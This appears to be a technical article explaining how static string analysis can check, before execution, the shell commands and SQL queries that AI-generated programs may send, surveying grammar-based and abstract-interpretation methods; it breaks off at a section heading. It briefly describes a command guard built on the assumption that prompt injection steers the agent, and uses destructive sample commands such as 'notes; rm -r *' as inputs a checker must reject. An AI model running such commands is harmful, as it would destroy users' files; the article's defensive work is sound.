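# Static string analysis of generated code: checking commands and requests against a grammar before they run

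## What is checked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Static string analysis works out, without running a program, which strings the program could produce at a given point in its code. Programming-language researchers developed it for ordinary software, which routinely builds database queries, web pages and shell commands from smaller pieces of text. Mistakes in how these are built may stay hidden until the program runs. The method also applies to generated programs, which are written by an AI coding agent (a language model connected to tools) and which a cautious operator treats as untrusted. Such a program can send text to a shell (the operating system's command interpreter), a database or a web server, which will act on it. If a tool can compute a set containing every string the program could send, and show that every string in the set is permitted, the operator knows before the program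 starts that it will send only permitted strings.

### Finished commands and programs that build commands

When an agent needs a directory listing, it can output the text `ls dir0`, and a guard between the agent and the shell can read the whole command before it runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such a guard in *CARE*. It receives one candidate command and a little context, such as the location of the workspace, then parses the command and returns allow, warn or deny. They assume that an attacker may steer the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads. The guard has no access to the user's prompt, the conversation or the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't need them to check the command's form.

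The agent may instead write a program. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes a database tool that takes a query in SQL, the standard database language. Depending on a setting, Anthropic's model Claude either calls the tool directly with a finished query or writes Python code that calls it. One example loops over five sales regions and sends a query for each. The five names are written in the code, so a reader can list the five queries. If the names came from a file or from the answer to an earlier query, the code alone would not show which queries the program sends. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, an experimental package, gives the model a single tool for writing code and runs the JavaScript it writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

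In Anthropic's design, the code pauses at every tool call until the developer's system returns a result, so a parser could still test each query as it arrives. But if the parser rejects the fourth query, the first three have already run. A check made before the code runs has to cover every query that any run could send, whatever the files contain and the earlier calls return.

Static analysis is useful only after the model has written the program. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, makes this distinction for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that agents load. A script has a fixed text in a language with known rules, so a tool can bound what it may do. The model's next direct call depends on its weights, its prompt and the sampling of its output, and programming-language analysers provide no useful information about it. A guard can check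 such a call only once the finished string exists.

### Languages, grammars and the two checks

In formal language theory a language is simply a set of strings. A regular language is a set that a finite automaton can recognise: a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads a string one character at a time, changes state by fixed rules, and accepts the string if it stops in one of certain designated states. Regular expressions are a compact notation for such sets. The expression

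`ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`

stands for the letters `ls` followed by any number of words, possibly none, where each word consists of one space and then at least one lower-case letter or digit. An automaton for it needs five states: the start, "has read `l`", "has read `ls`", "has just read a space" and "inside a word". It may stop after `ls` or inside a word. On `ls dir0` it ends inside a word and accepts. On `ls dir0; rm notes` it reaches the semicolon, finds no rule for that character, and rejects.

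Such a machine's only memory is its current state, so it cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth. Shell commands can nest this way, because a command can contain another command inside `$( )`, which can contain another in turn. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting. For example, the rule S → ( S ) S | ε, where ε is the empty string and the bar means "or", generates exactly the correctly nested sequences of round brackets. A context-free language is any set of strings defined by rules of this form, with a single symbol on the left of each arrow. Every regular language is also context-free. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) derive the requirement that a parser used to check input must be at least as powerful as the language it checks, and they advise against using a more powerful parser than the language requires.

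They use SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input changes the meaning of a database query, to explain why the receiver's own grammar is the wrong standard. The database accepts the attacker's query as valid, but the query is invalid for the database's job in the larger application. Similarly, `rm -r *` is valid shell syntax but may be wrong for the job at hand. The operator therefore writes a narrower target grammar, which defines the strings permitted at one sink. A sink is a point where a string leaves the program to be executed or sent, such as a call that runs a shell command.

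T is the language of the target grammar. A membership check tests whether one finished string w is in T, which the automaton above does in a single pass over w. An inclusion check tests whether S ⊆ T, where S is the set of all strings that the program could produce at the sink. S is usually infinite, so a tool cannot check its strings one by one and has to compare a finite description of S with the grammar.

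Inclusion checks of this kind are two decades old. *Precise Analysis of String Expressions* (Christensen, Møller and Schwartzbach, 2003) describes a Java analyser that computes, for each string expression, a regular language guaranteed to contain all its possible values. (They call sinks "hotspots".) Their opening example is a method that starts with the query `SELECT * FROM address` and, if it receives a non-zero identifier, appends `WHERE studentid=` and the number. The method compiles, but the programmer forgot the space before `WHERE`, so the query fails whenever the identifier is non-zero. Near the end of the paper they suggest checking the arguments of `Runtime.exec`, the Java method that starts an external command, against a permitted subset of shell commands, but their experiments covered only SQL, XML and the names of Java classes.

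### Three small programs

Three short JavaScript programs make the problem concrete. Program A builds a listing command for a number of directories and passes it to `run`, which hands it to a shell:

```
let cmd = "ls";
for (let i = 0; i < n; i++) cmd = cmd + " dir" + i;
run(cmd);
```

The target language is `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`. The call to `run` is the sink, and `n` is a whole number known only at run time. Depending on `n`, the program sends `ls`, `ls dir0`, `ls dir0 dir1` and so on. All of these strings belong to the target language, so Program A should pass.

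Program B has one more step before the call to `run`. It reads a name from a file and appends a space and that name:

```
cmd = cmd + " " + name;
```

The result is harmless if the file contains `notes`, but if it contains `notes; rm -r *`, the shell receives two commands, and the second deletes the files in the current directory. Nothing in the program's text rules out the second case, so a checker has to reject Program B even if the file's current contents are harmless.

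Program C appends the name only if it passes a test:

```
if (/^[a-z]+$/.test(name)) cmd = cmd + " " + name;
```

The test succeeds only for names made of one or more lower-case letters. Every string that Program C can send is therefore in the target language, whatever the file holds. Programs B and C differ only in this condition, so an analysis that cannot use it cannot tell them apart.

The target language is deliberately narrow. It does not allow hyphens, capital letters, slashes or semicolons, so it excludes some reasonable commands, such as `ls -l`. The analysis only determines whether a program follows this policy, and the operator must decide whether the policy is a good one.

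If `n` has no upper limit, no context-free grammar defines exactly the set of strings that even the harmless Program A produces (`ls`, `ls dir0`, `ls dir0 dir1` and so on), and so no finite automaton recognises exactly that set either. Every infinite context-free language contains an endless series of strings whose lengths rise in equal steps. In Program A, each new entry is at least as long as the one before, and the entries grow without limit as their numbers gain digits. The gaps between the strings' lengths therefore eventually exceed any fixed step, so the set contains no such series.

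### Why no tool can compute the exact set

A person can describe the set for Program A in words, but no tool can compute the exact set for every program. The lecture notes *Static Program Analysis*, based on material by the computer scientist Tom Reps, give the standard argument for a numerical variable, and the same argument works for strings. For any program M that needs no input, we can write a second program that sets `cmd` to `"ls"`, picks a random whole number r, runs M for r steps, changes `cmd` to `"rm notes"` if M has finished by then, and calls `run(cmd)`. If M runs forever, only `ls` can reach the sink. If M finishes, some choice of r is large enough for `rm notes` to reach it too. A tool that always computed the exact set could therefore decide whether any given M finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

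The argument also shows that no tool can even give a correct yes-or-no answer to the inclusion question for every program. Because `ls` is in the target language and `rm notes` is not, such a tool would solve the halting problem.

The same lecture notes describe the way round this, which is to build analysers that are reliable for only one of their two answers. For checking untrusted code, that answer has to be "accept". The analyser computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every string the program can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. An analysis is sound if it never misses a string that the program can produce. If the over-approximation lies inside the target language, so does every string the program can produce. If it does not, either the program can produce a forbidden string or the analysis was too coarse to rule one out, and the operator cannot tell which from the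 verdict alone.

Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts this with testing, which examines only some of the possible runs and can miss the ones that go wrong. A hundred trials of Program B with ordinary file names would reveal no problem. A sound analysis may accept a program only when it has covered every possible run. This matters especially for generated code because anyone who can influence the agent can also search for a case the checker missed.

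### Descriptions in place of strings

Abstract interpretation is the standard method for computing such a superset. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values in place of the values themselves. Søndergaard, in *String Abstract Domains and Their Combination*, uses a very small program to introduce it:

```
x = "foo"
if (*)
  x = "zoo"
```

The star stands for a condition whose outcome the analysis cannot predict. At the end, `x` is one of two strings. Suppose the analysis records only which characters may occur in a string. Its string abstract domain, meaning the descriptions it can use, then consists of sets of characters. The description of `x` is {f, o} after the first line and {z, o} after the assignment inside the branch. Where the two paths meet, the analysis combines these into one description that covers both, {f, o, z}.

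The concretization function, written γ, gives the meaning of a description as a set of actual strings:

γ({f, o, z}) = the set of all strings that contain no characters other than f, o and z.

This set includes `foo` and `zoo`, but also `zoffo`, Søndergaard's example, and infinitely many other strings that `x` never holds. Descriptions are ordered, with a ⊑ b meaning that γ(a) ⊆ γ(b), so b is either less informative than a or equal to it in meaning. The join of two descriptions, a ⊔ b, is the least description above both, which for character sets is their union. The greatest description is top, written ⊤, which means "any string at all". An analysis uses top where it has no information, for instance about the contents of a file. Metere's analyser also uses top for any construct it cannot summarise.

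Each operation in the programming language needs a counterpart that works on descriptions. For concatenation, the character domain takes the union of the two sets, since joining two strings introduces no new characters. The lecture notes state the general condition. If f is the real operation, applied to whole sets of strings, and f♯ is its counterpart on descriptions, then

f(γ(a), γ(b)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a, b)).

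The new description must include every string that the real operation can produce from strings that fit the input descriptions. If every operation meets this condition and every join covers both of its branches, the description that reaches the sink covers every run. *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* (2018) uses this approach for a small language modelled on JavaScript, with a domain that collects the string values a variable may receive at each point of the program.

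The hard part of designing a sound analysis is making it precise. An analysis that returned top for every variable would be sound, but it would reject every program whose sink has any restriction. If the sink after Søndergaard's program permits any string of lower-case letters, the description {f, o, z} is precise enough and the analysis accepts the program. If the sink permits only `foo` and `zoo`, the analysis rejects the program because the description also allows strings like `zoffo`. This is a false alarm, meaning the rejection of a program whose actual strings are all permitted. Cousot points out that false alarms are inevitable because of undecidability: for any sound automatic analysis, there are infinitely many correct programs that it cannot clear. A finer domain often removes a given false alarm but usually takes more computation.

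The character domain fails in this way on Program A. Before the loop, the description of `cmd` is {l, s}. One pass through the body adds the space, the letters of `dir` and, if the analysis has determined that `i` is a non-negative integer, the ten digits. A second pass adds nothing, so the analysis of the loop can stop. (Descriptions that also record the order of characters may grow with every pass, and then the analysis needs widening, an operator that makes them coarser until they stop changing.) The final set for `cmd` contains only characters that the target language allows, but it also covers `dir0 ls` and a string of three spaces, so the check fails.

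The description `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`, which keeps the order, succeeds. It also covers strings that never occur, such as `ls dir7 dir7`, but these are all in the target language, so they don't cause a rejection. For Program B, the analysis has to append a space and top, which correctly leads to rejection. Program C gets the same description, and therefore a false alarm, unless the analysis applies the result of the test to `name` and appends ` [a-z]+` instead of a space and top.

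## Turning a program into a grammar of its strings

A person who reads Program A can see that `ls( dir[0-9]+)*` matches everything it sends. One way for a tool to find such a description is to turn the program into a grammar. Each assignment to a string variable becomes a grammar rule, also called a production. The grammar then generates every string that can reach the sink, and possibly some that cannot.

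### From assignments to productions

Minamide (2005), in *Static Approximation of Dynamically Generated Web Pages*, built an analyser on this idea for PHP, a language for programs that produce web pages on a server. A variable such as `cmd` can hold different strings at different points, so the tool first gives each assignment its own variable, a form that compilers also use and call static single assignment. This makes the analysis more precise. If a program sends `cmd` while it holds `ls` and only afterwards sets it to `rm notes`, an analysis with one symbol for both values would wrongly include `rm notes` among the strings that might reach the sink.

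Where two paths through the program meet, the rewritten program has a φ-function, which takes the value from whichever path the run followed. Program A becomes:

```
cmd1 = "ls";  i1 = 0
loop:
  cmd2 = φ(cmd1, cmd3);  i2 = φ(i1, i3)
  if i2 < n:
    cmd3 = cmd2 + " dir" + i2;  i3 = i2 + 1
    go to loop
run(cmd2)
```

The productions can now be read off. An ordinary assignment gives one production, a φ-function gives two alternatives, and concatenation places symbols side by side. Writing C1, C2 and C3 for the three versions of `cmd`, and I for the text of the number, we get:

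```
C1 → "ls"
C2 → C1 | C3
C3 → C2 " dir" I
I  → 0 | [1-9][0-9]*
```

The symbols on the left are nonterminals, which the productions replace until only text remains. The sink receives `cmd2`, so a derivation starts from C2. For example, C2 becomes C3, then `C2 dir I`, then `C3 dir I`, then `C2 dir I dir I`, and finally `ls dir0 dir1`. Substituting C1 and C3 into the production for C2 leaves

C2 → "ls" | C2 " dir" I,

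which generates `ls` followed by any number of ` dir` entries. That is the description we wanted, and it lies inside the target language.

Reading each production as a constraint on sets, as Minamide does in *The PHP String Analyzer*, shows why the grammar misses no string the program can build. The production for C3 requires that if a string is in C2, then the same string followed by ` dir` and a number is in C3. Each step of a real run carries out one assignment. If the strings going into that assignment are in their sets, the result is in its set too, so no run, however long, can produce a string outside its set.

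The grammar omits the condition `i2 < n` and the assignment `i3 = i2 + 1`, so it allows any number in any round. This includes `ls dir7 dir7`, which is harmless here. The Java analyser of Christensen and colleagues describes an integer converted to text as `0|(-?[1-9][0-9]*)`, which allows a minus sign. If the production for I used that description, the grammar for Program A would also generate `ls dir-3`. The target language has no hyphen, so this would cause a false alarm unless a separate analysis of the numbers showed that `i` is never negative.

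Program B adds two productions, where Σ* stands for all strings:

```
N  → Σ*
C4 → C2 " " N
```

N describes the name read from the file. C4 now reaches the sink and generates `ls notes; rm -r *` among other strings, so the checker rejects the program.

### Operations other than concatenation

Programs also trim, replace and reverse strings, and an ordinary grammar has no production for these operations. Christensen and colleagues, whose design Minamide adapted, leave them in the grammar as explicit symbols and approximate them at a later stage. Their tool starts by building a flow graph, with a node for each string variable or expression and an edge wherever a value can pass from one node to another. Each node gets a nonterminal, and its kind determines the production:

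| Node in the flow graph | Production |
|---|---|
| A constant, or a number turned into text | X → a regular language |
| An assignment, or a point where paths meet | X → Y, for each incoming edge |
| Concatenation | X → Y Z |
| An operation on one string, such as `trim` | X → trim(Y) |
| An operation on two strings, such as `insert` | X → insert(Y, Z) |

In this format the production for C3 takes two steps, because each concatenation joins exactly two parts. The grammar grows only in proportion to the flow graph.

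Building a sound flow graph is the laborious part. Java's `StringBuffer` objects change in place, so the tool must work out which variables may refer to the same buffer. It must also analyze constants, null pointers and the assignments that can reach each use, all across method boundaries. Only this front end depends on Java, so a tool for another language could replace it and keep the rest.

Operations inside loops cause the most serious loss of precision. Suppose that Program A trimmed the command on every round:

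```
cmd = (cmd + " dir" + i).trim();
```

The production for the new value contains `trim`, whose argument depends on the value from the previous round. The tool therefore needs a description of the argument to describe the result, and a description of the result to describe the argument. Christensen and colleagues break such a cycle by computing which characters can occur in the result and replacing one operation production with "any string over these characters". For Program A, this gives the same description as the character domain, and so the same false alarm, even though trimming doesn't change any of the strings the program builds. Trimming the command once after the loop would avoid both the cycle and this loss of precision.

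The exact set of strings a program can produce may not be a context-free language. In Minamide's example, a string starts as `01`, and each round replaces `1` with `1z` and `0` with `x0y`. After n rounds the string is xⁿ0yⁿ1zⁿ, and no context-free grammar can keep the three counts equal. Minamide's tool uses the same fallback as the Java analyser and returns all strings over `x`, `y`, `z`, `0` and `1`.

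### From a context-free grammar to a regular language

Christensen and colleagues want a finite automaton for each sink, so they enlarge the context-free language to a regular one, adapting an algorithm that Mohri and Nederhof had used in speech recognition. An analysis that computes with automata from the start reaches a regular result by widening instead.

The algorithm first groups nonterminals that can lead back to one another, such as C2 and C3 in Program A. Each pass through that loop adds text only on the right, which a finite automaton can generate, so the algorithm leaves the group unchanged. The language may not be regular when recursion adds text on both sides, so that a nonterminal A can produce αAβ with neither α nor β empty. Nederhof, in *Practical Experiments with Regular Approximation of Context-free Languages*, calls such a grammar self-embedding and proves that a grammar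 without this property always generates a regular language. Some self-embedding grammars also generate regular languages, but no algorithm can recognise all of them, as Eğecioğlu (2009) points out in *Strongly Regular Grammars and Regular Approximation of Context-Free Languages*. A tool therefore has to check the grammar's form instead.

Christensen and colleagues illustrate the transformation with this grammar, which a short recursive method could produce:

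```
S → T S | a
T → S +
```

An S is either the letter `a` or two smaller S's joined by a plus sign, so the strings are `a`, `a+a`, `a+a+a` and so on. S and T lead back to each other, and the production S → T S has recursion on both sides. The algorithm gives each of them a partner, S′ and T′, which stands for whatever may come after a completed S or T. It then rewrites the productions:

| Original production | Replacement |
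|---|---|
| S → T S | S → T, T′ → S, S′ → S′ |
| S → a | S → a S′ |
| T → S + | T → S, S′ → + T′ |
| none, but S is at a sink | S′ → ε |

The top row means that an S may begin with a T, that another S may follow the T, and that whatever follows this inner S also follows the outer one. The production S′ → S′ does nothing. Each new production has at most one nonterminal from the group, always at the right-hand end, so it translates into a step of an automaton. One derivation is S, `aS′`, `a+T′`, `a+S`, `a+aS′`, `a+a`. The language is `a(+a)*`, where `+` is an ordinary character, and it is the same as the language of the original grammar.

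The last row of the table is their refinement. If every primed symbol could vanish, the grammar would include T′ → ε, and `a+T′` could become `a+`. If `a` were a shell command and the plus sign were `&&`, which joins two commands, the analysis would report incomplete commands that the program never sends. They therefore let a primed symbol vanish only if its partner is at a sink or is used by another group.

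When the original language isn't regular, the transformation can't preserve it exactly. Eğecioğlu gives the example of a grammar for the strings (ab)ⁿaⁿ, in which n copies of `ab` precede n copies of `a`. The result allows one or more copies of `ab` followed by any number of `a`s, so the two counts can differ. In a closely related construction, Nederhof traces the loss of precision to returns from recursion. Two rules may both use A, one with β after it and the other with β′. The automaton has one shared set of states for A and no record of which rule led there, so it can enter A from the rule with β and continue with β′.

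The approximation can introduce errors much worse than a mismatched count. One of Eğecioğlu's grammars generates no string of between two and seven letters, yet its approximation contains every non-empty string over the alphabet. He obtains a regular language that again excludes those lengths by applying the transformation only at selected points in the recursion. Nederhof instead attaches a bounded history of rule positions to each state, which makes the result more precise but the automaton larger. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) uses this construction to rank possible next tokens when repairing faulty code. It relies on the approximation being a superset of the original language, so that every valid repair keeps a probability above zero.

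Once the grammar is regular, Christensen and colleagues store it as a hierarchy of small automata that can refer to one another, and build a full automaton only for the sinks. At this stage the tool replaces `trim` and the other remaining operations with operations on automata. The size of the final automaton can in theory be doubly exponential in the size of the hierarchy, but their experiments showed no such growth.

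They also wrote a deliberately awkward test program, which uses recursion, a loop, trimming and replacing square brackets with round ones to produce arithmetic such as `((2*1)+0)`. The analysis took 0.9 seconds. In the strings its result allows, the opening brackets come first and a closing bracket follows each operation, but the numbers of opening and closing brackets can differ. The result also allows `+` and `*` in any order, although the program does all its multiplications first. This is because the program calls one method twice, once with each operator, and the analysis merges the two calls. Treating them separately would restore the order of the operators, but the numbers of brackets could still differ.

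### Measurements on Java programs

In their 2003 experiments, Christensen and colleagues checked SQL queries in nine Java programs from the web, mostly examples from database textbooks and manuals, with 26 to 591 lines each. They compared the strings at 29 sinks with a regular language covering common queries. The string analysis found two errors and raised no false alarms. On a 1 GHz Pentium III with 1 GB of memory, it took 0.8 to 5.7 seconds per program, plus the 5 to 10 seconds usually needed for loading and parsing.

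One error was in a guest book that placed an email address from a web form between single quotation marks. The tool produced the shortest syntactically invalid query, which ended in `VALUES (0,''','','','')`. The email address here is a single quotation mark. A visitor who can enter that character can end the quoted value early and add their own SQL, so the syntax check had found an injection flaw.

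These were small programs by people with no reason to evade a checker, so the absence of false alarms is only modest evidence about generated code. The largest program in the other experiments, a conference management system of 3,764 lines with 279 sinks, took 86 seconds to analyze. A third group tested whether the tool could predict which Java classes a program would load by name. It found the exact classes in simple cases but failed where the names came from outside the program, which was also the obstacle in Program B.

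Christensen and colleagues let programmers get around that obstacle by casting a string to a regular expression. In Program B, the programmer could cast `name` to `[a-z]+` before appending it. When the program runs, the cast tests the string and throws an exception if it doesn't match, so the analysis can assume a match in all the code that follows. This works even for untrusted code, provided the code cannot tamper with the cast, because the run-time test enforces the assumption.

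The Java tool has not kept pace with the language. The latest release listed on Aarhus University's *Java String Analyzer* page is from November 2009. *Static Type Checking for Database Access Code* (Kirz, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer checker for Java database code, partly with AI-written code in mind. This checker takes a simpler approach to strings, getting queries from a component that tracks constant values. The paper describes automata-based analysis of dynamically built queries as complementary. A list of constants would be enough for a query written out in full, but not for Program A with an unlimited `n`.

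### Keeping the grammar context-free

Minamide skips the regular approximation. His main example is a loop that adds a `0` to the left of a string and a `1` to the right:

```
for ($i = 0; $i < $n; $i++)
  $x = "0".$x."1";
echo $x;
```

The dot is PHP's concatenation operator, and `echo` writes to the web page. The program doesn't set `$x` initially, so the user of the tool supplies an input specification, which gives a type or a regular expression for each input. Here it declares that `$n` is an integer and that `$x` starts as `abc` or `xyz`. The grammar is

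X → abc | xyz | 0X1,

and it generates exactly the strings with equal numbers of `0`s and `1`s around `abc` or `xyz`. The Mohri–Nederhof transformation would turn this into `0*(abc|xyz)1*`, which also contains `0abc`.

This difference can change the result of a check even when the target language is regular. For example, a target might permit only strings of odd length, which a two-state automaton can recognise. Every string that the loop produces has length 2n + 3, so the context-free description passes. The regular description fails because it includes `0abc`, which has four characters.

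Minamide then adds `str_replace("00","0",$x)` after the loop. This operation replaces each pair of zeros with a single zero, so `00abc11` becomes `0abc11`. He models it as a transducer, a finite automaton that writes output as it reads. When the transducer reads a first `0`, it writes nothing and moves to a second state. If the next character is another `0`, it writes one `0` and returns to the start state. If the next character is anything else, it writes the held-back `0` and then that character. A third state handles an unpaired `0` at the end of the string.

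Applying a transducer to a context-free language always gives another context-free language, and an algorithm can compute the new grammar. In this case it is

```
S → abc | xyz | X1
X → 0abc | 0xyz | 0S1
```

Going from S to X and back adds one `0` on the left and two `1`s on the right, because the replacement halves the number of zeros. Stopping at X covers strings that originally had an odd number of zeros. For example, the replacement turns three zeros into two, and S generates `00abc111`. The grammar still describes the program's output exactly, even though the program contains both a loop and a replacement.

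Minamide classifies 38 functions from the string section of the PHP manual. Of these, 31 are transducers or simpler character-by-character mappings, so the tool can model them exactly outside a cycle. For others it uses a superset of the possible outputs, such as any 32 hexadecimal digits for the hash function `md5`.

The input specification needs as much scrutiny as the program. If it allows for any input from a browser, the result holds for every visitor. If an operator analysed Program B assuming that `name` contains only lower-case letters, the tool would accept the program, but a file containing `notes; rm -r *` would still cause it to delete files, because the specification, unlike a cast, adds no check to the running program.

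Minamide ran the analyser on six publicly available PHP programs, using a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor and 4 GB of memory:

| Program | Lines | Productions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| webchess | 2,224 | 450 | 0.36 |
| schoolmate | 8,085 | 9,505 | 39.92 |
| faqforge | 843 | 443 | 0.16 |
| phpwims | 726 | 226 | 0.13 |
| timeclock | 462 | 1,233 | 0.15 |
| tagit | 890 | 6,961,180 | 4,933.17 |

The outlier, tagit, is a bulletin board that applies 17 replacements in a row to the same text, turning markers such as `[b]` into HTML tags. Each replacement can multiply the size of the grammar, so the grammar grows exponentially with the number of replacements. Even to get this result, he had to comment out a loop containing a replacement, the only operation cycle he found in the six programs.

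The analysis found real mistakes. In tagit, the code cleaned the variable `$tagitname`, but other files used `$tagitnames`, which left an opening for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a page other people view. All six programs could produce invalid HTML. To check that opening and closing tags match, the analysis compared the grammars with regular languages that limit how deeply tags can nest.

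In *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities*, Wassermann and Su extended Minamide's analyser and tried it on larger programs. The string analysis of e107, a content management system of 132,850 lines, took 3 hours 39 minutes on a 3 GHz machine. A news system with only 7,961 lines took 3 hours 14 minutes, even after they had removed two sections full of replacements. A program's length is therefore a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. A checker for generated code needs a time limit, and to remain sound it must reject any program it hasn't finished analysing.

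Minamide's tool also ignores the conditions of `if` statements. One program printed an opening `<b>` tag in one branch if a number was zero and in another branch if it wasn't, then printed a single closing tag. Exactly one of these branches runs, but the grammar allowed both or neither, so the tool raised a false alarm. Program C would fail for the same reason. Where a branch begins with a regular-expression test, Wassermann and Su intersect the grammar with the language of the expression. This recovers part of the missing information, enough for Program C to pass. The intersection also exposes faulty tests. One application checked a user ID against `[0-9]+` without requiring the whole string to match, so any text containing a digit got through, and the tool reported the flaw. Of Wassermann and Su's 24 reports about data that users control directly, five were false alarms.

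Keeping the grammar context-free preserves matching counts that the regular approximation discards, but the grammar can grow very large. Neither method preserves equality between two uses of the same variable. In an example from Minamide's talk about the Java analyser, a program prints a string `s` of `a`s and `b`s, then some number of `c`s, then `s` again. The regular description of the output is `(a|b)+c*(a|b)+`, which includes `acb`, a string the program can never print. A context-free grammar also allows such strings, because it expands each occurrence of a nonterminal independently. If a generated program puts one file name into a command twice, neither method can show that the two names are the same.

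## What an analysis remembers about a string

A grammar extracted from a program keeps most of the code's information about how its strings are built, but it can grow to millions of productions. Abstract interpretation can use much smaller descriptions, which may record only a string's length or its first few characters. These are quick to update, but for Program A most of them discard information needed to check a string against the target language `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*`.

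### Lengths, characters and ends

The simplest domain records one constant string, or top. Joining `ls` with `ls` gives `ls`, and joining it with any other string gives top. Concatenating two constants gives a constant, but if either side is top, so is the result. A string-set domain extends this to at most k strings. Its join is the union of two sets, and its concatenation pairs every string in one set with every string in the other, which takes up to k² steps. Any result with more than k strings becomes top. When k is 3, the set can hold all the strings from a program that chooses among three fixed commands. Program A can produce a new string in every round of its loop, so its set exceeds any k and becomes top.

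The length domain records a string's minimum and maximum possible length as [l, u], where u may be infinite. The join of [2, 2] and [7, 7] is [2, 7], which also includes the lengths 3 to 6. Concatenation adds the bounds, giving [l + l′, u + u′]. Amadini, Gange and colleagues (2018) note in *Reference Abstract Domains and Applications to String Analysis* that every operation takes constant time. In Program A the upper bound rises with each round, so the analysis has to widen it to infinity, giving [2, ∞].

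Character inclusion refines the plain character domain, which recorded only the set U of characters that may occur. A description [L, U] also has a set L of characters that must occur. The join takes the intersection of the L sets and the union of the U sets, while concatenation takes the union of both. The amount of computation depends on the size of the alphabet, not the length of the strings. For Program A, L is {l, s}, and U also contains the space, the letters of `dir` and the digits. This rules out the string of three spaces that the plain domain allowed, but not `dir0 ls`. It also proves that the command contains no semicolon, pipe or dollar sign. If the operator's policy banned only such characters, Program A would need no more precise analysis.

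A prefix-suffix description ⟨p, s⟩ covers every string that starts with p and ends with s, and the two may overlap. The join takes the longest common prefix and the longest common suffix. Concatenation is very simple:

⟨p, s⟩ · ⟨p′, s′⟩ = ⟨p, s′⟩.

According to Søndergaard, most operations in this domain take time proportional to the combined length of p and s. The formula discards s and p′, the text on either side of the point where the two strings join. In Program A, the analysis keeps the prefix `ls` after the loop but no suffix, because `ls` ends in a letter and the longer commands end in a digit. The description therefore covers `ls; rm notes`. Empty strings also lose information, because the description of the empty string is ⟨ε, ε⟩, which is top. If a program sets `cmd` to `""` and then appends `ls`, the description becomes ⟨ε, ls⟩, which doesn't specify how the command begins.

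### Descriptions of a string's interior

The bricks domain of Costantini and colleagues can describe the middle of a string. A brick [S](i, j) stands for at least i and at most j strings from a finite set S, placed end to end, and a full description is a sequence of bricks. In Søndergaard's example, the brick [{ab, c}](1, 2) approximates the set {ab, c, abab, cab, cc} and covers only one extra string, `abc`.

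The analysis concatenates two descriptions by writing one sequence after the other. Joining them is harder because the sequences may differ in length. One sound method pads the shorter sequence with empty bricks, then merges the two string sets at each position and takes a repetition range that covers both. Comparison also requires some care because different sequences can describe the same strings. For example, [{a}](2, 2) and [{aa}](1, 1) both stand for `aa`.

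If `n` were at most 10, bricks would be enough for Program A. The sequence

[{`ls`}](1, 1) [{` dir0`, …, ` dir9`}](0, 10)

covers every possible command and lies inside the target language. Without a limit on `n`, the numbers can have any length. A brick cannot contain another brick, so it cannot repeat "` dir` followed by some digits" as a unit. The closest single brick puts ` dir` and the ten digits into one set and repeats it without limit, which allows `ls0`.

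Dashed strings use the same notation, but S is a set of characters. They can record that `ls` comes first and that only spaces, digits and the letters of `dir` follow, in any order.

Park and colleagues use sets of "atomic" regular expressions, each made up of fixed characters and Σ*, which stands for any string. This restricted form makes it practical to test whether one description covers another. For Program A, the set {`ls`, `ls dirΣ*`} records that every command longer than `ls` begins with `ls dir`, but Σ* could contain anything, including a semicolon.

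For each domain, the table gives a possible description of the string at Program A's sink, and one string that fits the description but that the target language forbids. The descriptions for the last three domains are about the best available, and a particular analyser might find coarser ones.

| Domain | Description of `cmd` at the sink | Forbidden string it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | top | `rm notes` |
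| Up to k strings | top | `rm notes` |
| Length | two or more characters | `rm notes` |
| Character inclusion | contains `l` and `s`, otherwise only spaces, digits and letters of `dir` | `dir0 ls` |
| Prefix and suffix | starts with `ls` | `ls; rm notes` |
| Bricks | `ls`, then ` dir` and digits in any order | `ls0` |
| Dashed strings | `ls`, then spaces, digits and letters of `dir` in any order | `lsdir` |
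| Atomic expressions | `ls`, or `ls dir` followed by anything | `ls dir; rm notes` |

Every row leads to a false alarm. The target language allows any number of entries, each with any number of characters, so describing it requires one repetition inside another. For Java, Choi and colleagues used a less restricted class of regular expressions that allows one repetition inside another but not two side by side. This class can express `ls( dir[0-9]+)*` if the analyser's limit on nesting is high enough. Beyond that limit, widening flattens the expression. An analysis can also use the full class of regular languages as its domain, but this takes more computation.

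### Domains built for JavaScript

Analysers for JavaScript use string descriptions for a different purpose, which is to work out what an expression such as `obj[y]` refers to. A JavaScript object maps property names to values, and the names are strings. Even the first element of an array has the name `"0"`. The analyser must therefore determine which strings `y` can hold.

*JSAI* (Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues, 2014) describes how its analyser's string domain developed. The team began with constants and top, which stands for any string. They then divided unknown strings into numbers and non-numbers, an idea from the analyser TAJS, because arrays have numeric names for their elements alongside names such as `length`. This was still too coarse. An unknown name could match any property of an object, including those inherited from JavaScript's built-in objects, so every lookup with an unknown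 name returned built-in methods such as `valueOf` and `toString` among its possible results. A domain that could exclude any chosen set of strings would solve this but take much more computation. They instead gave the built-in names their own category, so that the analysis can record "some unknown string, but not one of the special names".

Three analysers use variations on this design:

| Analyser | Exact strings kept | Categories after that |
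|---|---|---|
| TAJS | one | whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295; everything else |
| SAFE | up to k, by default one | numeric strings, including `-3`, `0.1` and `NaN`; everything else |
| JSAI | one | numeric strings; special names; everything else |

For a variable that may hold `foo` or `NaN`, TAJS records "not an unsigned integer" and JSAI records "not special". With its default setting, SAFE records top, because it counts `NaN` as a number but not `foo`. Concatenation loses more information, because joining two non-numeric strings can produce a numeric one, as `N` and `aN` produce `NaN`. For Program A, these domains can record at best that the command isn't a number or a special name, which isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to run.

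### Combining descriptions

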